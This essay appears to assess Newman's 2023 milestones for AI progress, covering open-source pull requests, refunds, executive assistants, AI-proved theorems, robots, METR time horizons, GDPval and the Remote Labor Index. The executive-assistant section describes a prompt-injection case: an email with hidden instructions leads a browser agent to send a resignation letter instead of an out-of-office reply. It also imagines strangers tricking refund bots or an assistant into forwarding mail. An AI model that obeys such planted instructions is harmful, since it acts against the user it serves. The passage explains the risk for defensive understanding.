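Newman's milestone is about strangers' issues, however, and the difficulty there has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a widely used tool for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. He often sees AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has, though he notes that people's code has the same faults.

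Lamb attributes this to pull requests now taking much less effort to create than to review. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he complained that contributors seemed to answer his comments within minutes by pasting in unedited AI output. Good review can still make such work usable, and in one case it reduced a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191.

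Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal software SwiftTerm, has had a better experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) describes an early attempt, close to Newman's test, in which somebody set an agent to work on all of his open issues at once in a private copy of the project. He judged that none of the fixes were worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes have gone from wrong or lazy to roughly right, and he estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI.

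The shortage of reviewers slows the self-pollution that Newman predicted, because an issue stays open while its fix waits for review. It also affects the milestone by leading maintainers to change their rules. DataFusion now declines pull requests from fully autonomous agents and limits outside contributors to three open at a time. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that GitHub has begun letting projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators.

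Some projects go further and ban AI-generated contributions. In November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks these policies, listed 22 such projects. AI's success rate on their issues is zero, however good its code is, so acceptance rates now reflect these policies as well as code quality. The Godot game engine project rejected a small bug fix that de Icaza had already tested in production, because he disclosed that he had used AI.

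The open-source milestone is partly met. AI systems fix many real issues, and maintainers accept many of the fixes. But a person usually chooses the task or takes responsibility for the result, and there is no good evidence that AI can resolve a high percentage of issues on its own, including the large ones. Newman's milestone for programming tasks of increasing length doesn't depend on review by maintainers, because researchers set the tasks.

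### Customers' refunds and executives' email

Newman also wanted to see whether businesses would let AI make open-ended decisions with real stakes while talking to outsiders. His example was handling an upset customer who wants a refund. The models of 2023 were too easy to trick. Newman thought a model might believe a customer who claimed to be a wizard and to have cast a spell forcing it to pay. If businesses supervised an AI no more closely than their human staff, that would be strong evidence that models had become harder to fool. Automated fraud checks on card payments don't count, because they work mainly from numbers instead of conversation.

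This milestone is partly met. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, including refunds and disputes. But many refunds follow automatically from a written policy, and the announcement did not show how much discretion the assistant had. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company would recruit human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

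The milestone also has a loophole that Newman did not mention. A business might let an AI that is still easy to fool approve refunds of up to $20, because the occasional fraud costs less than paying staff to check. To close the loophole, the milestone would need a minimum sum, or evidence that people had tried hard to cheat the system and failed.

Newman next proposed an AI executive assistant that screens correspondence, answers routine emails, manages appointments and books travel. It would need to remember its employer's preferences over long periods and resist manipulation by anyone who could email it. He imagined a stranger emailing Jeff Bezos's assistant and telling it to forward a month of Bezos's messages.

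In December 2025, OpenAI described a very similar attack in a post about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email containing hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent to resist that attack, but said the general problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

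The executive assistance milestone is also partly met. Agents can read mail, write replies and make bookings, but the milestone requires significant numbers of people to rely on them for the whole role. Newman admitted that this was imprecise and did not suggest a number. He was building his own "attention firewall" in 2026, so existing products presumably didn't do everything he wanted.

### New theorems and discoveries

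The clearest success is in mathematics. Newman proposed three related milestones, for new theorems, scientific discoveries and engineering designs. To count, a result would have to be relevant and as difficult as work published in a competitive journal or used in a commercial product.

Several results in the autumn of 2026 met that standard for theorems:

- Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. One concerned 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow essentially with the square of the list's length, but the proof lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.
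- The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain problems. According to The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, its system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model.
- An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades, by constructing a counterexample. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*
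- Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital (December 2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*

The first of Newman's three exclusions covers results that people find interesting only because an AI produced them. It doesn't apply to these problems, because mathematicians had worked on them long before AI could help and would have celebrated a solution from anyone.

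The second covers narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The autumn proofs came from general models, including an internal version of Gemini 4. Some of these models ran inside software designed for research, but that doesn't make them single-purpose programs like AlphaFold.

The third exclusion covers flukes. Newman thought that even the first few results might be partly due to luck, but that several across different areas would be strong evidence of a new level of ability. These four results came within about two months, each in a different area, from two companies' models.

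The theorem milestone is therefore met. Human guidance mattered in the number theory result, so it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. For the invariant subspaces result, however, Anthropic's researchers only had to confirm the argument.

The scientific discovery milestone is partly met. Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, also found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). Cryptography is close to mathematics, though, and an AI can check much of its work there by calculation. The proofs are little help in judging whether AI has met the milestone in engineering design or in sciences that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

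### A good novel

Newman included a novel among his milestones partly to get away from science and technology. Writing one also requires keeping characters, plot and theme consistent through a long project. He wanted a book with conventional merits, written and edited without significant human input. He distrusted sales as a measure because an AI's book could sell well for accidental reasons.

As far as is publicly known, this milestone has not been met. No AI is widely known to have written a well-regarded novel on its own. Models can produce a coherent text of the right length, but a good novel requires more than that.

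It would be hard to tell whether an AI had met this milestone. Curiosity may sell a book if the publisher reveals that an AI wrote it, as happened with Racter's, but nobody can count the book if the publisher keeps quiet. In a fairer test, critics would judge AI and human novels without knowing which was which. The test would also have to limit how many drafts the AI could submit, since a person who picks the best of 10,000 books has done much of the editor's work.

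### Laundry in an unfamiliar house

Newman's only physical task was for a robot to walk into a random house and do the laundry, clean up or cook a meal. It would have to do this consistently in several homes that neither the robot nor its developers had seen before. It would be allowed to talk briefly with the owner about where things were kept, as a house-sitter would.

The milestone is partly met. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. This directly tested the hardest condition, an unfamiliar house. But the robots did not always succeed, and tidying a bedroom is easier than washing, drying and folding a family's clothes.

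Robots are more reliable in controlled settings. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. However, a factory can keep its parts in the same place every day, which few households can do with their belongings.

### Newman's verdict on his own list

Newman was not satisfied with most of his list. He concluded that only doing laundry and acing the Putnam mathematics competition seemed to meet every criterion.

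AI has since passed the Putnam test. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition problems. The best human contestant scored 90.

Newman's choice of the Putnam is odd because it is a proxy test by his own description. Its problems are self-contained, contestants have a few hours to solve them, and nobody pays for the answers. A perfect score has no direct effect on the economy. He had objected to the bar exam on much the same grounds.

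Newman's choice of the Putnam is easier to understand in light of his closing summary of the criteria, where a milestone must relate directly to progress on crucial abilities "and/or" impact on the world. The Putnam meets the first criterion if it tests mathematical insight. But the bar exam could qualify in the same way as a test of legal reasoning, so the looser wording needs some way to distinguish good proxies from bad ones.

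One way is to check whether the ability carries over to real work, and so far the Putnam has been a better guide than the bar exam. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 but could not practise law. DeepSeek published its Putnam result in November 2025, and the proofs described above followed about a year later, in the order Newman had expected. The Putnam result did give early warning of those proofs, although they came from different and stronger models, and a good score did not guarantee that the same model could do research.

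In trying to apply his four criteria, Newman discovered what is in effect a fifth, resistance to self-pollution, which means that AI can't use up the supply of tasks. The Putnam and laundry both meet it, because mathematicians write new Putnam problems every year for human students and clothes get dirty again however many robots there are. Open-source issues don't meet it, although they are much closer to real work than a mathematics competition is.

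Laundry is the better of his two choices because it is a real and renewable task. Its wording also needs to exclude remote control by a person, because a crowd watching the robot fold shirts might never know.

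## Length of task as a measure

Newman's 2023 list of milestones included one for programming: completing a software project that takes a person X hours. Unlike a pass-or-fail milestone, such as a robot finishing the laundry, this one can be made harder by raising X as AI improves, so nobody has to invent a new kind of test each time AI passes the old one.

In the same year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a similar scale for all mental work. He defined a t-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most experts who have time t to do them. A one-minute AGI only has to beat experts who get a minute per task. Ngo wrote that a one-month AGI, which has to beat experts who spend a month of working hours on each task, would necessarily surpass people at founding start-ups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries.

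Newman and Ngo had proposed length of task as a measure but had no measurements. METR published some in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when an AI system can complete it at a given success rate, usually 50%. Newman commented on drafts of the paper.

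A time horizon is much narrower than Ngo's t. METR tested software and research tasks rather than most cognitive work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not necessarily better than an expert. Kwa and colleagues point out that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as one-month AGI.

### How METR calculates a horizon

In the 2025 version, the calculation had five steps:

1. METR assembled 170 tasks that a program could score. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
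2. Professionals with about five years' experience, on average, attempted the tasks against the clock. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow attempt distorts less. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the time themselves.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure.
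4. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. METR read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% and plotted it against the model's release date.

The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve with logarithms, as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the logistic function. If a task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and p is one half. p is 80% when (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

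In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was five times shorter, it could do 22-minute tasks 80% of the time, and β was about 0.86. Every fivefold increase in task length then divides the odds of success by four. On this curve, o3 would have a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour task and about a 6% chance of completing a 46-hour one.

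METR's calculation of the horizon leaves out how long the AI takes. A 50% success rate at a given task length largely reflects a mix of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance on each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with roughly 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running the model again therefore helps less than one might expect.

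People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks, so a 50% success rate for an AI model is better than it sounds.

Between 2019 and early 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It seems to have grown partly because models got better at recovering from mistakes. When METR's researchers read a sample of failed attempts, they found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 out of 31, compared with 2 out of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1.

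### From 27 hours to a working month

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, or 167 hours, as the task length to watch for. One reason was Ngo's argument about one-month AGI. Another was that new employees become useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might also be able to learn the background to a job.

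A working month is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about nine and a half months, until early September 2027. In 2025 the central estimate from the long-run trend was mid-2029, although Kwa and colleagues noted that 2027 or even late 2026 was plausible if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

Forecasters rely heavily on calculations like this one. The AI Futures Project, which models when AGI will arrive, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

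### Why the sum is uncertain

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, and METR has had to keep changing them. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated existing models on an enlarged set of tasks. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Because horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. November's longer doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, does not necessarily mean that progress had slowed since January, because the tasks had changed again.

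Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, illustrates the same problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model released in September would have a horizon of about 46 hours, but the best figure in November was 27 hours. Progress may have been slower than METR's rate, the new tasks may be harder for AI at the same human length, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high.

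The last of these is quite possible, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old task set had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those were more often guesses. Because the best models failed so few tasks, small choices in the analysis also started to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

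More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and probably cost more than a million dollars. If each task took 167 hours, the attempts would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for this. METR averages only people's successful attempts, which understates how long tasks take them, and accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

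That is reassuring about the trend, but it covers only some kinds of error. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the hard tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the easy ones, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. Errors that differ between easy and hard tasks do occur. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths come from annotators' estimates, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

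The table shows how much some of these assumptions matter. In every row except the last, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Time until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, as METR estimates | 9.5 months |
| Present horizon really 2.3 times longer | 5 months |
| Present horizon really 2.3 times shorter | 14 months |
| 80% success required, with a horizon one-fifth as long | 18 months |
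| 27 hours now, but doubling every 207 days | 18 months |

Even a large error in the estimate of the present horizon moves the forecast date by only a few months, because the horizon doubles quickly. The doubling time and the required success rate matter more. An employer who needs work done correctly four times out of five would wait almost twice as long as METR's headline figures suggest.

METR's task lengths also depend on whom it times. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who already knew the code might finish it in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The shorter time is the more relevant one for most firms, because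 the people they would be replacing already know the job.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Long tasks should be harder because they have more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If it halves its error rate, it can complete a 138-step task with about the same success rate. If this explanation is right, steady gains in reliability would produce the doubling that METR observed.

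METR's tasks fit the expectation well on the whole. The time a task takes humans explains 83% of the variation in average success rates in the 2025 data. But Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that among the 228 tasks of the later set, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look the same on METR's chart.

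They also see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the present ones will follow the straight line. The curve could flatten again or become steeper, and the estimate of nine and a half months depends on it doing neither. But they found some support for METR's trend. They calculated a general ability score for each AI, without converting it into hours, and put the scores on the same scale as METR's horizons. The two followed almost the same trend. The chart is a good record of how much models have improved at these tasks, even where hours are a doubtful unit.

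Outside software, the relationship between length and difficulty is much weaker. METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng compared different kinds of task in July 2025 and reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an AI operates programs by looking at the screen and clicking, than for software. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in visual computer use. Those figures describe models that are well over a year old, but they show that a horizon in one kind of work is a poor guide to the horizon in another. For questions about videos, human time barely predicted success, and METR doubted that the measure was sound.

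On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, AI does not succeed less often on projects that take humans longer. Freelance projects differ so much in kind that length may be one of the less important differences between them.

The largest study of the question, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), covers ordinary jobs. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They gave each example to five of 41 language models, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

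Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that standard. From that rate, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people lowers the chance of success by only 6.6 percentage points, to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope from METR's data and found it four times as steep, which would lower success from 60% to about 34%. They detected no effect of length in roughly half of the 22 occupation groups.

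Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers. METR's very short tasks don't explain it, because the slope stayed steep without them. Workers' inaccurate estimates of task length could have flattened the curve, but only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. The contrast between software and other work doesn't explain the difference alone, since the curve for computing and mathematical occupations was nearly as flat as the overall one.

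The design of their survey suggests another reason. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed and asked for at most 700 words. When a week-long job produces only two pages, much of the week probably goes into finding information, which these prompts already supplied. The study is good evidence that long jobs aren't harder for AI once somebody has gathered the material, but weaker evidence about an agent that has to do the whole job.

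A flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. The horizon in this study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's. Yet between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose only from 60% to 70%. On a curve this flat, a gain of six or seven percentage points multiplies the horizon by ten. On METR's steeper curve, the same gain would multiply it by only about 1.8. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate at a fixed task length, which is also worth checking when comparing horizons between different kinds of work.

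### Level and slope

A defender of the time horizon can accept most of this evidence. Messy work may lower the trend without changing its slope, in which case AI will become just as capable at messy work, but later. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon 40 times shorter is 19 months behind, and one 100 times shorter is 24 months behind.

Kwa and colleagues found some support for this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources were limited or the situation changed while the AI was working. At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance on messier and tidier tasks improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. Even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, though, which real work seldom has, so the test covered a narrow range. They did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to replace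 a software engineer.

METR's newer tests include tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. These results are consistent with models performing worse on such tasks than on automatically scored ones, but they don't show whether models are improving at the same rate on both.

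Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error on a large scale. Progress on messy work may not have sped up. If the horizon for messy work still doubles only every 207 days, the 40-fold to 100-fold gap is a delay of three to four years.

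AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which bear more directly on the question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The 50% horizon for this work therefore seems to be a few hours at most, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks, although the two figures may not describe the same models.

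Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated by METR's method are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He argues that the slope is also different, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

His evidence on the level is strong, because it agrees with what METR and OpenAI found, but his evidence on the slope is weaker. He did not have METR measurements for the same models, so he estimated their horizons from an index that combines many other benchmarks. He also had only four months of data from one company. And as agents improve, researchers probably give them harder jobs, which would hold down the measured horizon, just as clearing the easy issues holds down the score on Newman's open-source milestone.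 A company could avoid this by keeping a sample of past jobs and giving them to each new model.

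## Paid work as the test: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR chose most of its tasks because a program could score them. Two benchmarks from October 2025 use paid work instead. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI systems on documents that professionals produce, such as quotes and reports. The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. In February 2026 the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval tasks, but on only about 4% of the freelance projects.

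### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The researchers considered only occupations done mainly on a computer, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks in the O*NET catalogue were digital. From these, they chose up to five in each sector with the highest total wages. GPT-4o classified the tasks, and the researchers weighted them by relevance, importance and frequency.

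This produced a list of 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, in sectors that make up about three-quarters of US GDP. The benchmark covers only part of each occupation. For registered nurses, for example, GDPval can test only paperwork, not patient care.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and an expert's completed work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

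OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had other experts from the same occupations grade the work done on them. Each grader saw the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work sometimes contained its own name. Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed only 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Picking winners at random would give 50%. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but an average over nearly 2,000 is much more reliable.

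### Parity with professionals

The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The best model when GDPval was released was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

A model whose wins and ties add up to 50% still loses more often than it wins, though people often treat that score as parity. GPT-5.2 Pro is past parity by either measure, since it lost only 26% of its comparisons.

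Some of the early losses had little to do with professional skill. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Winning a comparison is also different from saving an employer time, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

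T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to check its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs without AI. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, so T comes to about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but a professional who used it would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without it. A professional who used GPT-4o would take longer than one working alone.

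The professional breaks even at a win rate of about 28%. At 74%, with the same checking time, the professional would finish a little under twice as fast and spend about half of that shorter time checking. The gain is worthwhile but much smaller than a reader might expect from a model that has overtaken the experts.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they rated about 29% of it unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. They rated most of the rest as either usable but weaker than the human version, or better than it.

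### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought finished work instead of asking experts to write new tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers had done an average of 89 jobs each on Upwork. The researchers kept 240 of 550 projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, music and data dashboards.

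Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and the version the professional produced. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, and the median was 11.5. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has minor flaws, the AI's may have similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

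The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were accurate. They re-examined all the AI work that the evaluators had accepted, and found no wrong rejections when they checked AI work on 50 random projects. Because that sample is small, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, which would have made the best automation rate at release about 8% instead of 2.5%.

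The best system at release was the AI agent Manus, which completed six projects. They were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than the average project. Evaluators found poor quality in nearly half of all the AI work and missing parts in more than a third. One system delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes included sound editing, logos, reports and simple interactive charts.

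Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the results since then. The table shows some of them, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

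The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a July record of 16.1%, which would match 37 of the 230 projects that the developers keep private. That record predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best rate in late 2026 is probably higher.

The rise is too large to be chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for Manus. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which could easily be chance.

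The rise reflects a better test setup as well as better models. Some of the first agents had a time limit of one hour, and none could spend more than $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

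Nobody reran the older models in this setup, so it is hard to say how much the setup contributed, but much of the gain probably came from the models. Brand and Burnham report that the developers had already extended the time limit and added software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%. Fable 5 also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same July setup, although it had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

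### Why the two scores are so far apart

The gap persists when the same model takes both tests. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 scored 71% and 2.5%, although it ran at a higher reasoning effort on GDPval. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the GDPval score rose by about 32 percentage points, while the Remote Labor Index score rose by only about 0.8 points, or two projects.

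The main reason is the type of work. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The model gets a spreadsheet of prices, looks up World Health Organization standards on the web and produces another spreadsheet. Most GDPval tasks similarly combine research and writing, which language models do well.

A typical Remote Labor Index project is to redesign an engagement ring. The client wants to replace the ring's rectangular emerald-cut stone with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The AI gets a photograph and a table of specifications. It has to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

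The client has paid for a 3D model as well as an attractive picture, and the two have to match. The AI has to operate a 3D design program and look over the result for mistakes. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety said a client would not accept the ring as finished work.

The available software also made such projects harder. Agents worked on Linux computers, which cannot run standard professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes. Some of the early agents also had to use a separate video generator that often garbled text. The low score therefore reflects the limits of the tools as well as those of the models.

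The tests also treat flawed work differently. A client needs every part of a project, and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators could fail one as soon as they found a critical flaw. If a system gets each of five required parts right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the project only about 17% of the time. In a GDPval comparison, work with a flaw can still win if the expert's version is worse overall.

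GDPval is stricter in another respect. Usable work that is slightly weaker than the expert's loses on GDPval, but the Remote Labor Index can count it as a success if a client would accept it. So the differences in strictness don't all affect the scores in the same direction.

Both tests supply all the information the AI needs, so the amount of context doesn't explain the gap. Having this information makes both tests easier than an office job. When OpenAI shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. A complete brief is more realistic for a freelancer, who often knows little about the client's business.

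Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor in which AI must find the relevant documents among unrelated files. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts only about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%. The unrelated files may be one reason, though Mercor had also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. Project length is a poor explanation for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because longer projects there were no harder for AI.

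The choice of projects widened the gap further. Mazeika and colleagues excluded Upwork's content writing category and related ones because AI could already do many of those jobs. Their fixed set of projects avoids the self-pollution that Newman expected of freelance marketplaces, but excluding work AI can already do lowers the score in much the same way. The 15.8% is a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI could do, because it describes the part that was still difficult in 2025.

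### The automated judge that failed

Human grading is slow, especially on GDPval, where each comparison takes over an hour on average. Grading one model on the public tasks takes about 2,000 hours of experts' time. Evaluations for the Remote Labor Index averaged 11.4 minutes, which comes to about 137 hours per model with three evaluators for each project. They were quick partly because the early AI work had obvious faults, and Mazeika and colleagues expect them to take longer as the work improves.

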